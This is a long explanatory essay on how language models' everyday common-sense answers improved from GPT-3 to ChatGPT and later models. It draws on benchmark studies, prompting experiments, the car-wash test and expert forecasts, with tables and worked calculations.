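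Several users tried to improve GPT-3's answers to the question "What food would you use to prop a book open, and why?", which hardly anyone would have written about. At first it often suggested a banana, which is a good choice but also a likely guess for any question about food, and it could almost never explain the choice.

One user then presented the question as part of an experiment comparing a friend with GPT-3, and had GPT-3 write both sets of answers. It chose a can of food when answering as the friend, because a can is heavy and has a flat bottom, and a book when answering as itself, for the same reason. When the user asked about fruit instead, it chose an apple as the friend, for its size and weight, and a grape as itself, because a grape "has a flat surface". The user concluded that GPT-3 had the understanding but that its output was often nonsense.

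According to the prompt, even the best AIs struggle with common sense, so bad answers from the character called GPT-3 were a reasonable continuation. GPT-3 also wrote a bad answer for a character in a conversation on AI Dungeon, where it played Stephen Hawking. When asked how many cookies are on three plates with one cookie each, it had Hawking answer eight. It then wrote the user's next line, in which the user corrected Hawking and gave the answer as three.

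These examples show that GPT-3 could sometimes do better than its wrong answers suggested, but not how often. Another user objected that the new prompt had changed several things at once, making it hard to tell what had helped. A user who just changed the ending to "and why would that work?" also got the can of food, with the explanation that its weight would keep the pages open. The users tried only a few questions, though, and one had chosen the can before seeing that others got it too, so some of the agreement may come from the answer being obvious.

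Mind Matters reports that BIG-bench's developers found sensitivity to wording in models of every size, not just GPT-3. Scores rose with model size for some wordings but stayed at chance for others, however large the model was.

### Asking for the steps

Chain-of-thought prompting is a more systematic way to get better answers. The prompt includes worked examples with intermediate steps, so the model writes out its own steps before it answers. Each step becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, which lets the model use a fact it has just written down.

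Wei and colleagues tested this on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each need more than one fact to answer. One of their examples is whether a pear would sink in water. In the written steps, a pear's density is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than water's, so the pear would float.

| Model | Direct answer | With steps | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 55.6% | 53.5% | −2.1 |
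| PaLM, 62 billion | 58.4% | 63.4% | +5.0 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 68.6% | 77.8% | +9.2 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 62.4% | 65.4% | +3.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 65.9% | 65.4% | −0.5 |
| code-davinci-002 | 67.1% | 73.2% | +6.1 |

The main text of the paper gives 75.6% for the largest PaLM when it wrote out its steps, which would make its gain 7 points. Either way, the prompt brought out some ability that didn't show when the model was asked directly. But the prompt didn't raise the score of text-davinci-002, the model closest to ChatGPT in the table. The smallest InstructGPT model fell from 21% to 1%, far below what guessing would score. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often got lost or repeated themselves and never reached an answer.

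Chain-of-thought prompting helped even less on CommonsenseQA, where a question often depends on a single everyday fact. PaLM gained 2 points and text-davinci-002 lost 6. This suggests that the method would have done little for most comparison questions. If a model has learned the rough weights of a toaster and a pencil, comparing them takes only one short step, though writing both weights down first might still help.

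Chain-of-thought prompting can explain what people saw in December 2022 only if ChatGPT wrote out steps without being asked. When it did, users got some of the benefit from an ordinary question. Anyone who compares those answers with GPT-3's one-line replies is comparing two ways of answering as well as two models.

### What does instruction tuning add?

Instruction tuning could improve answers by bringing out knowledge a model has gained from ordinary text, or by teaching it the tasks themselves. A test in *20Q* (De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues, 2022) comes close to separating these two explanations. It uses questions from the guessing game Twenty Questions, such as whether an anchor is heavy or whether a pen can fly.

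They trained GPT-3 models on 815 of these questions and tested them on 2,500 others. Beforehand, they removed every test item whose topic or question resembled one in the training set. A model couldn't have learned about anchors from the training questions, only how to play the game. The scores are F1, which combines how many of the model's "yes" answers were right with how many of the true yeses it found:

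| GPT-3 model | No examples | Four examples in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | 58.8 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| 6.7 billion | 58.5 | 54.5 | 66.4 |
| 13 billion | 59.7 | 48.9 | 74.5 |
| 175 billion | 61.1 | 67.1 | 82.5 |

The right answer is yes for 42% of the test questions, so a program that always said yes would score

2 × 0.42 / (1 + 0.42) ≈ 59%

Without examples, even the largest GPT-3 barely beat that. After one training pass through 815 questions, it scored 82.5. When De Bruyn and colleagues hid the topic, so that the model had to answer whether "it" was heavy without being told what "it" was, the score fell back to 59.4. The trained model was therefore using information about anchors and pens, nearly all of which must have come from its original training.

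The smallest model did not improve after training on the same 815 questions. If the training had supplied everything needed to answer, it should have improved too. This supports the view that training brings out knowledge a model already has, although larger models may also learn a new task faster.

Instruction tuning shows a similar pattern. Wei and colleagues cite the FLAN experiments, in which tuning worsened models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only those with 68 billion or more. That fits the idea that small models have little ability for tuning to expose. But the threshold varied. Other researchers soon got a similar benefit from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design, and human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to much larger untuned models.

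There is also evidence that training can teach a task. When Talmor and colleagues trained programs to compare sizes, one that had never learned to predict words, and so had no knowledge from ordinary text to expose, still reached 74% on objects it hadn't trained on. Olmo 3's narrow gains in Spiesberger and colleagues' puzzle experiment are further evidence of this. A model that has practised many kinds of question could improve on all of them in this narrow way, which is why task contamination matters here.

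De Bruyn and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same game, so the training may have taught GPT-3 how to apply a general question to a particular object, as well as getting it to use facts it already had. For everyday questions, the two effects are hard to separate. A model that has stored how much a toaster and a pencil weigh but can't compare them when asked has only part of the ability.

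### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

A sudden gain from increased size probably didn't cause the change from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Wei and colleagues presume that text-davinci-002 was the same size. A jump with size could explain why the largest GPT-3 model did better than the smaller ones, but not why a later model of the same size did better than GPT-3. Longer training or better data could have lowered the later models' loss past a threshold at which the ability appears. OpenAI hasn't published the losses that would settle this, but the smooth curves for HellaSwag and WinoGrande make such a threshold less likely for common sense.

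To estimate the part that elicitation played, one can split the gain in two:

total gain = (old model, best method − old model, plain question) + (new model, plain question − old model, best method)

Results on COPA, the test of plausible causes and effects, can be used to separate the effect of scoring from other changes. GPT-3 scored 47% when it had to write the answer and 92% when OpenAI compared the probabilities of the two endings, so the scoring method accounts for 45 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 97%, which leaves 5 points for everything else. But 92% is so close to the maximum that COPA could not have shown a large improvement in the model.

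Scores on POSQA rose 17 points when the questions were yes-or-no, but only 4 points when the question named both objects as possible answers. A better way of answering therefore probably accounts for about 13 of the 17 points. The comparison starts from a version of InstructGPT, so it covers only part of the change from GPT-3.

HellaSwag and WinoGrande are less affected by how a model phrases its replies, and OpenAI gave GPT-3 worked examples on both. GPT-3.5 still made 30% fewer errors than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and about 17% fewer on WinoGrande. Some of that improvement may come from clues in the answer options or from training on similar tasks, but better prompting or scoring probably explains little of it.

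Most of the visible change on simple written questions probably came from how the models answered, with a smaller gain in what they knew. This judgement rests on a few tests and may not hold for other kinds of common sense. Collier and colleagues didn't test the 2020 model on ART with a good prompt, so nobody knows how many of the everyday questions it would have got right.

Researchers also can't tell from the available data how much of the larger share came from exposing knowledge GPT-3 already had and how much came from teaching it tasks. To find out, they would need to tune one copy of GPT-3 on ordinary instructions and another on the same instructions without the comparison questions. If both copies improved equally on new comparisons, the tuning would have brought out an ability GPT-3 already had. If only the copy that had practised comparisons improved, the tuning would have taught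 it the task.

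## Do the answers hold up when the questions are new or altered?

A model that has learned the weights of a toaster and a pencil may still fail to compare them. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by asking ten language models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The models, which anyone can download, came from four families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

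The questions covered ten numerical attributes, including the height of buildings, the population of countries and the heat of peppers. Most attributes had about 1,000 entries, which make far more pairs than web pages compare, so a model could rarely answer by recalling a comparison it had read. The questions test encyclopaedic facts, and many adults couldn't answer them. But every river, for example, has an agreed length, so researchers can ask a model for the lengths of two rivers separately and check them against its answer about which is longer.

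### Knowing two numbers and comparing them

Lehmann and colleagues used three measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons that the model gets right when asked directly. Numerical accuracy is the share it would get right if someone asked it for both numbers and compared them. Internal consistency is the share of direct answers that agree with the model's own numbers. The invented replies below show how the three can come apart:

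| Model's two estimates | Direct answer | Pairwise | Numerical | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube 2,900 km, Nile 6,700 km | The Nile | right | right | yes |
| Danube 2,900 km, Nile 6,700 km | The Danube | wrong | right | no |
| Danube 7,000 km, Nile 6,000 km | The Danube | wrong | wrong | yes |
| Danube 7,000 km, Nile 6,000 km | The Nile | right | wrong | no |

Numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy throughout. The smallest models barely beat guessing on direct comparisons, although they would have scored higher by using their own numbers. Many of the errors were therefore like the one in the second row, where the model had the facts it needed but named the wrong river.

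The method may exaggerate this gap. Lehmann and colleagues asked for each number in three ways and kept only the model's most confident reply. For each comparison, they used 12 prompts (six wordings, each with the names in both orders) and counted every answer. The model might also do better on comparisons if they kept only its most confident answer.

### Order, fame and association

Lehmann and colleagues suspected that, instead of comparing numbers, the models were using three cues: which name comes first, which thing is more famous, and which name is more closely associated with words such as "longest".

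It is hard to tell whether a model uses these cues, because they often lead to the right answer. Mount Everest is famous because it is the highest mountain, so a model that picks the more famous mountain will look as if it knows heights. The researchers therefore labelled each question by whether each of the three cues favoured the right answer, and whether the model's own numbers did. They then built a set with equal numbers of questions for each of the 16 possible combinations of labels. In this set, fame favoured the wrong answer as often as the right one, whether or not the model's numbers favoured the right answer.

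They measured the effect of each cue with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = (accuracy when the cue favours the right answer) / (accuracy when it favours the wrong one)

A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. The last two columns of the table convert the ratios into scores for a model that answers half of the balanced questions correctly.

| Cue | Risk ratio | Score when the cue is right | Score when it is wrong |
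|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the names (Qwen3-1.7B) | almost 2 | 67% | 33% |
| The model's own numbers (largest models) | about 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| Fame | about 1.1 to 1.25 | 52–56% | 44–48% |
| Word association | about 1.05 to 1.15 | 51–53% | 47–49% |

A model that always followed its own numbers would score 100% when the numbers were right and 0% when they were wrong. Even the largest models were far from doing this consistently.

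The order of the objects was the strongest of the three shortcuts in all ten models, and in most of the small and medium-sized ones it mattered more than the model's own numbers. This makes it more plausible that GPT-3 was choosing the second object when it answered Lacker's five questions about weight, though the ten models are newer than GPT-3.

Word association, such as the link between "elephant" and "heavy", had the weakest effect, changing the models' answers only a little. It favoured the wrong answer in half of the balanced questions, so any strong reliance on it would have shown up in the results.

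### Size in lists of numbers

Lehmann and colleagues measured word association with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They averaged the lists for five words that suggest a high value, such as "longest", to get v⁺, and did the same for five words that suggest a low value to get v⁻. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction that runs from short to long. The score of a river with embedding e is

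score = cos(e, v⁺ − v⁻)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The same method can rank household objects. Suppose the direction from light to heavy is (1, 0), a toaster is (0.6, 0.8) and a pencil is (0.28, 0.96). Their scores are 0.6 and 0.28, so a program that picks the higher score would choose the toaster as the heavier object. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers instead of two.

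This kind of information is crude, but it contains a lot about size and weight, which is how the simpler program in *Verb Physics* beat guessing so easily. In *Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context*, Kondo, Sugawara and Aizawa (2023) trace such tests back to GloVe and ELMo, two early ways of turning words into numbers. They describe comparing sizes as one of the easiest physical common-sense tasks for language models.

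That makes it hard to separate a shortcut from knowledge. If "toaster" lies further than "pencil" in the direction of heavy things, the model has learned something true about toasters, and a person who asks which is heavier gets the right answer. The association becomes a problem when it conflicts with better information the model also has, as in the balanced questions about rivers.

### Larger models that knew less

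Two medium-sized models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, had more accurate numbers than some much larger models but did worse on direct comparisons. To find out why, Lehmann and colleagues looked at questions on which a model's numbers and the three surface cues pointed to different answers. They compared the questions where the model's answer matched its numbers with those where it matched the cues.

The largest models tended to follow their numerical estimates when the two estimates were far apart. On average, the gap between the estimates (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.79 standard deviations larger when these models followed the estimates than when they followed the cues. For the smallest models, the difference was almost zero, at about 0.04. The larger models also relied more on their estimates when those estimates were accurate and consistent across wordings.

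A calculation with invented figures shows how this can make up for knowing less. Two models each use their numbers on half the questions and guess on the rest. The small model's numbers are right on 80% of pairs, and it uses them on a random half:

½ × 80% + ½ × 50% = 65%

The large model's numbers are right on only 76% of pairs, but it uses them on the half where they are most reliable, and there they are right 92% of the time:

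½ × 92% + ½ × 50% = 71%

The larger model scores higher despite having less knowledge. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that scaling may improve models as much through better choice of strategy as through more knowledge, but they add that their analysis is descriptive. Pairs with very different values are easier in many ways, and a large model might get them right by a method that uses neither its numbers nor the three cues.

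The researchers also let the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before answering. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points and internal consistency by nearly as much. Consistency did not come close to 100%, as it should have if the models had written down both numbers and compared them. In many of the transcripts, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce figures to support it. In others, its figures differed from the ones it gave when asked for them directly, or it ran out of space before answering.

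None of the ten models was as large as GPT-3, and the researchers tested only questions with numerical answers. The trend across model sizes suggests that larger models depend less on word order, but the risk ratios are not estimates for ChatGPT.

### When the context reverses the usual sizes

The questions so far have had the same right answer regardless of context. A house is normally bigger than a light bulb, but if a story puts a house inside a light bulb, the bulb must be bigger. Kondo and colleagues wrote 139 sentence templates that imply which of two things is larger, and filled them with everyday nouns to make 1,112 examples. Some imply normal sizes, such as a newspaper covering a pen, and others imply unusual ones, such as a handkerchief covering a desk. The model has to say which object is bigger "in this situation".

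Researchers tested text-davinci-003, the GPT-3 model that OpenAI released in the same month as ChatGPT, along with several older models and crowd workers.

| | Usual sizes | Reversed sizes | No context |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 50% | 52% | 49% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 69% | 41% | 64% |
| text-davinci-003 | 86% | 42% | 76% |
| People | 81% | 80% | 79% |

Text-davinci-003 scored within 3 points of people when the questions had no context. It scored higher than people when the context matched the usual sizes, but below the 50% expected from guessing when the context reversed those sizes. A low score on the reversed examples partly reflects knowledge, because a model with no knowledge of sizes would not favor the wrong answer. BERT-Large had almost no such knowledge and did better on these examples than either of the stronger models.

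A model's average score across the two kinds of example indicates how much it used the context. A model that ignores the context and goes by usual sizes will gain on one kind about as much as it loses on the other, so it should average around 50%. This assumes the two kinds are equally hard, which is only roughly true.

| | Average, contexts with "in" or "into" | Average, other contexts |
|---|---|---|
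| text-davinci-003 | 75% | 54% |
| People | 83% | 78% |

text-davinci-003 often accounted for the fact that a thing must be smaller than what it is in, but it made almost no use of the size clues in verbs such as "cover". When a verb was the only clue to the sizes, and the sizes were reversed, it answered 30% of the questions correctly.

When POSQA stated the sizes, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed them instead of giving its usual answer, even when they were false. The two results are consistent if these models used sizes stated in the context but gave the usual answer when they had to infer them. However, the results come from different models, and some of Kondo and colleagues' contexts are disputable. For example, a handkerchief can lie on a desk without hiding all of it. About a fifth of the human answers also disagreed with the official ones.

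### A car wash 50 metres away

In February 2026 a question about washing a car became a popular test of chatbots. The user says the car wash is 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models, put the question to 53 models in its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to answer "walk" or "drive" and had a space to give its reason.

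On a single run, 11 models answered "drive" and 42 answered "walk". Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, points out that two of the 11, Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro, gave an absurd reason. Their explanation was that walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving, because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy.

Opper then ran every model ten times. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, five models were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). GPT-5 was right seven times. GLM-4.7, which had failed the single run, was right six times, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 wrongly answered "walk" all ten times. So a newer version could do much worse than its predecessor, and a small, older model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite could beat both.

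Ten runs are enough to separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.2 but not to show that a model is reliable. A model that is right 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting ten out of ten:

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

Some people objected that humans would fail the question too. Opper had a survey company, Rapidata, put it to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. That was a higher rate than for 48 of the 53 models, but it is low for a question that any adult can supposedly answer. Rapidata collects answers through short optional surveys in phone apps, where some people tap without reading. For random tapping to account for all of the 28.5% who chose to walk, 57% of people would have to tap at random, since half of them would choose to drive. That seems too many, so some people probably read the question and chose to walk.

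They may have taken it to be about whether such a short trip is worth driving, or assumed that the car was already there. A better survey would have checked for carelessness. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compares everyday reasoning in people and models, gave people a second look at each question they had got wrong and then asked them to justify their answer.

Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for the models' answers. The reasons they gave, collected in Opper's *1x run results*, are mostly the short distance, the fuel saved and the exercise. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer was that walking "will allow you to easily transport your car to the wash". That answer recommends walking even though it mentions getting the car there, so it doesn't assume the car was already at the car wash.

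Results for later models are mixed. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated poll of 35 models, 22 chose to walk, including GPT-5.4 Mini, and 12 chose to drive. In another Opper poll with the same title, 36 of 49 votes were for walking, including one from GLM-5, which had passed the single run in February. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, chose to drive in its one recorded vote on Opper's site, explaining that walking would leave the dirty car at home.

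By then the question was no longer new. When Sonar Pro chose the car in another poll on Opper's site, it cited the published car-wash test and repeated the test's explanation of why models fail. Sonar Pro can search the web, so it could look up the answer. Other models could have trained on the same pages, so testers can now learn very little from a correct answer to this exact question.

### Testing reliability on purpose

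A single famous question can't give a failure rate. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind tried to measure one in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026). They used 544 simple questions that had never been public, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked 18 models each question repeatedly.

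The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. On a lenient measure that allows retries, all five scored 100%. On a strict measure that requires consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the lenient and strict scores the reliability gap. It ranged from 7.6 points for the best model to 80.1 points for the worst.

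A strict score well below the single-attempt score isn't by itself evidence of a further weakness. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, its chance of getting several answers in a row right is

0.97⁴ ≈ 89% for four answers

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% for sixteen answers

The leading models' average of 86% is therefore no worse than a few scattered errors might produce. The strict score is still useful for anyone who wants to use a model for a routine task without checking the results, because they need every answer to be right.

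The way the researchers chose the questions affects the scores too. Each family grew from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. People also had to find the question simple and a failure on it shocking. The exam was therefore built around known failures, like Marcus and Davis's list from 2020, and its error rates don't apply to everyday questions in general. However, this filter is easy to pass. If all five models were right 97% of the time on some question, there would still be a

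1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

chance that at least one of the 20 attempts went wrong.

Google reports in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that leading models made significant progress on the exam over six months. Some of this would have happened anyway, because the questions were picked after five models from the spring of 2026 or earlier got them wrong. A later model with different weaknesses would do better on these questions even if it made just as many mistakes on simple questions overall.

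Little of the exam tests common sense, either. Only 4 of the 136 families test everyday physical reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers were on questions about what is visible in a picture. Extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. The leading score of 92.4% therefore doesn't measure how well a model answers questions like the one about the toaster. If most of a model's errors involve pictures, its accuracy on written questions is higher than its overall score.

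### Questions on which people disagree

These tests assume that each question has one right answer. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, did not make that assumption. They used ratings of 4,407 statements from 2,046 people, each of whom rated 50, and had 35 models rate all the statements. The ratings recorded whether the respondent agreed with each statement and whether the respondent thought most other people would.

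A respondent's consensus score is how often their own opinion matches the majority's. The awareness score is how often they correctly predict the majority opinion. The researchers combine the two as

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

One of the statements is "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Of the 21 people who rated it, 12 agreed. Claude 3 Opus disagreed but correctly predicted that most people would agree, so the statement lowered its consensus score and raised its awareness score.

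Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, did better than 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus did better than only about a third. One version of GPT-4 scored 78.4%, less than 2 points above GPT-3.5's 76.8%. Flan-T5-XXL, a small model by comparison, scored 80.4%. Within model families, models ten times larger scored about 9 points higher.

A model loses points here for holding a minority view about a proverb, even if nobody could call the view mistaken, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the large improvements on other tests. People also have a slight advantage because their own votes help decide the majority, but Nguyen and colleagues got similar results with a version of the score that deals with this.

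The study is more useful as a warning about human baselines. People varied widely, so there is no single human level for a model to reach. The researchers also cite audits of common-sense benchmarks in which new raters contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers. A model that scores below 100% on such a benchmark may be disagreeing with the benchmark's designers on questions where many people would too.

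### Fragile knowledge or unreliable use?

A model that does well on ordinary questions could fail on an altered one for either of two reasons. Its knowledge may consist of associations that give right answers only when questions resemble its training text. Or it may have the knowledge but use it unreliably, because it sometimes follows a habit or a superficial cue in the question instead.

In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a May 2026 essay, the blogger chorrocks leans towards the first view. He or she blames "statistical pressure pushing in the wrong direction", and argues that fixing one kind of failure reveals nothing about the others. On this account, models ignore the purpose of the trip because text about short distances so strongly favours walking. The errors with reversed sizes look similar, since text-davinci-003 went by the usual size of a desk even when a sentence had just implied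 a different one.

The results on rivers and mountains support the second view. If the models had lacked the knowledge, asking for the two numbers separately would not have produced better answers than asking for the comparison. Letting the models reason first also made their comparisons more consistent with the numbers they gave.

There is also some evidence that rewording a question can change a model's answer. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), researchers asked four models factual and arithmetic questions in seven equivalent wordings, repeating each wording five times. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On one test, Qwen-3 8B's answers disagreed 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. Five attempts were also more likely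 to include a right answer when each used a different wording than when all used the same one.

Like the losses on reworded WinoGrande items, this shows that a model's success depends on how a question is asked. It partly fits both views. A model that answers correctly under one wording must have had the information in some form, but a critic can fairly call that knowledge fragile if the right answer appears only under that wording.

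The two views differ more clearly over the car wash. GPT-5.2 was wrong ten times out of ten, which isn't what people usually mean by unreliable. But a strong cue can make a model repeat the same mistake every time, even if it has the relevant fact. Opper's test had no question to check whether GPT-5.2 has the fact, but a tester could ask it whether a car parked at home can go through a car wash 50 metres away. If it answers no and still recommends walking, it has the fact but isn't using it. If its answer is confused, it may not have the fact.

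The evidence that models use stored information unreliably is stronger when the answer depends on facts such as lengths and heights. When a model has to work out what a situation requires, as in the handkerchief and car wash examples, the failures could equally come from weak reasoning about individual facts it has stored reliably. For someone who needs the answer, the cause of the errors matters less than how often they occur.

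The distinction matters more for predicting what later models will do. If their knowledge is fragile, each new generation should pass the questions that critics have published but fail new ones about as often as before. If they have the knowledge but use it unreliably, failures on new questions should also become rarer as models get larger and reason for longer, and the remaining failures should occur mostly where a strong cue favours the wrong answer. The larger models' better use of their own numbers is some evidence for the second prediction, but Lehmann and colleagues tested no model above 32 billion parameters.

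Humanity's First Exam may help to settle this, because only about a fifth of its questions are public and later models can't easily have trained on the rest. But its scores will mislead if the questions are always ones that the previous generation of models got wrong, and Google has invited the public to send in more questions that current models get wrong. A fairer comparison would give old and new models the same new everyday questions, which nobody had tried on any model beforehand.

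## How did the change alter what experts expected of AI?

An expert who saw ChatGPT answer questions that GPT-3 had failed might conclude that language models can do more than the expert had thought. They might also expect other abilities to arrive sooner, or stop trusting arguments that models will never do some particular thing. An expert can change their mind in one of these ways without the others. For example, someone could accept that a model compares toasters with pencils correctly and still expect that no such model will ever clear a table.

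Records of what people said before November 2022 help show whether they changed their minds, because people often remember a surprise as something they had half expected.

### Language researchers in mid-2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural-language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022, after PaLM and text-davinci-002 came out but before ChatGPT did. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

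| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Tests that use only text can measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |

The gap in the first row was the largest in the survey. Researchers thought nearly half their colleagues agreed with the statement about scale, but only about one in six did. The statement is extreme, though, because it covers every important problem and all the computing power that might exist this century. A researcher could reject it and still expect the next model to answer correctly that a toaster is heavier than a pencil. None of the statements was about everyday questions, so the survey doesn't show that the field expected models to keep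 getting them wrong.

The third row matters more for how researchers would react to ChatGPT. Nearly two thirds denied that text-only tests can measure understanding, so they could see a model answer any number of questions correctly without changing their minds about whether it understood anything.

The even split on understanding is less exact than it looks. Mitchell and Krakauer give the number of respondents as 480, but that is everyone who completed the survey. The percentages cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of the people who qualified. Americans made up 58% of them, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and 61% of Americans agreed that a text-only model could understand language. For the total to come to 51%, about 37% of the others must have agreed. With the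 association's share of Americans, agreement would be

0.35 × 61% + 0.65 × 37% ≈ 45%

This is rough, because the survey also reached few researchers in Asia, whose views may differ from those of the other non-Americans.

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Mitchell and Krakauer wrote that AI researchers had until recently agreed that machines don't understand what they process, but no longer agreed. One researcher who had talked with Google's LaMDA thought such systems understood many concepts "in a very real sense", and accused doubters of "AI denialism". The psychologist Alison Gopnik thought both sides were using the wrong categories, and that these models were more like libraries than agents. ChatGPT later gave far more people a reason to join the dispute.

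### The pushed table and the fried eggs

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued on Lex Fridman's podcast that a language model, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text anywhere explains this.

LeCun's claim is the argument from reporting bias with "never" added, and it has the same weakness, because text can imply what nobody states. For example, when a waiter in a novel carries a tray of glasses across a room, the glasses arrive with him, which implies that they moved with the tray. LeCun also made the claim harder to test by stating it publicly, because a transcript of the interview explains what happens to the object.

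That August, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning made a much broader claim. Their essay, as quoted by Mitchell and Krakauer, predicted that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". A model's answers to a few questions about tables could refute the January claim but not this one, because human intelligence includes much more than answering questions.

In June 2022, The Economist published *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, in which the cognitive scientist listed nine questions that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3. When asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, GPT-3 answered that they typically eat toast and fruit. It also gave a date for the second time the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt, and a world record of 18 hours and 33 minutes for walking across the English Channel. Hofstadter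 called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 was unaware of its own cluelessness.

Lacker had found the same weakness two years earlier, and Cammarata had shown that a suitable prompt could get GPT-3 to reject nonsense. Hofstadter didn't report his full prompt, his settings, or how many questions he had tried. So the examples show what GPT-3 would do when its prompt included no warning that a question might be absurd.

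He also thought that GPT-3 did well mainly on questions whose answers are in publicly available text. His nine examples don't test this, because they were all nonsense questions. Testing it requires sensible questions that nobody had answered online. On Collier and colleagues' questions of that kind, text-davinci-002 did much better than guessing, so it can't only have been repeating published answers.

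Hofstadter wrote that the self-knowledge he thinks consciousness requires was "at least decades away", so it would be unfair to treat the article as a failed forecast about common sense. He allowed that networks which could also see, hear and act might eventually recognise absurd questions. He also admitted that he had never expected to live to see what neural networks could already do, and asked readers not to hold him to his dates.

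### What they said afterwards

Hofstadter had publicly changed his views by the following summer. In a podcast interview released on 29 June 2023 and discussed in the LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk*, he said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and that this showed how naive he had been.

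The network's design surprised him, and he didn't present his surprise as a response to better answers about eggs or toasters. According to the post, he had also been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, so part of his apparent conversion after ChatGPT may have been a decision to voice existing worries in public.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies these models, shortened his forecast for when machines would become smarter than people. In May 2023 he told The New York Times that he used to think such machines were 30 to 50 years away, or even further. He wrote on Twitter that week that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence.

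Others accepted that the models had improved but kept their main objection. In an April 2023 TED talk, Yejin Choi, who co-wrote *Verb Physics*, showed GPT-4 wrongly answering that cycling over a bridge suspended above nails and broken glass would probably cause a flat tyre. In January 2025, Marcus and Davis conceded that GPT-3's old mistakes had gone, but not that the models understood the world.

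LeCun kept his conclusion too, but his examples changed. In a March 2024 interview on the same podcast, which HackerNoon reprinted, he pointed out that language models can pass the bar exam but can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can. Nor can they learn to clear a table and fill the dishwasher, which a ten-year-old learns on the first try. Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of his January talk in Davos that year, reports his argument that none of the industry's work on language models will produce a robot that can clear a dinner table. By then he had left Meta to start a company with a different approach.

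In 2022 LeCun's example was a fact that he said a model would never learn, and by 2024 his examples were skills that he said it couldn't acquire. A chatbot's answers could have disproved the first claim but can't disprove the later ones, so his argument is now narrower. He could reasonably reply that his point was always about the physical world and that he has merely found better examples.

These are a handful of famous people who are easy to find because they said something quotable. Their statements show that some experts came to think more highly of the models after ChatGPT and that others conceded that the models had particular abilities. The statements don't show how common either reaction was. Neither does the 2022 survey of language researchers, because it covers only the period before ChatGPT.

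### When could machines do every task?

Forecasts are the only evidence for which researchers asked the same question before and after ChatGPT. Katja Grace's project AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The question is about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

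The definition sets a very high bar. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, stresses that it covers all tasks, including physical ones. Respondents were asked to ignore the advantages of simply being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. They were also asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

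| Answers collected | Respondents | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

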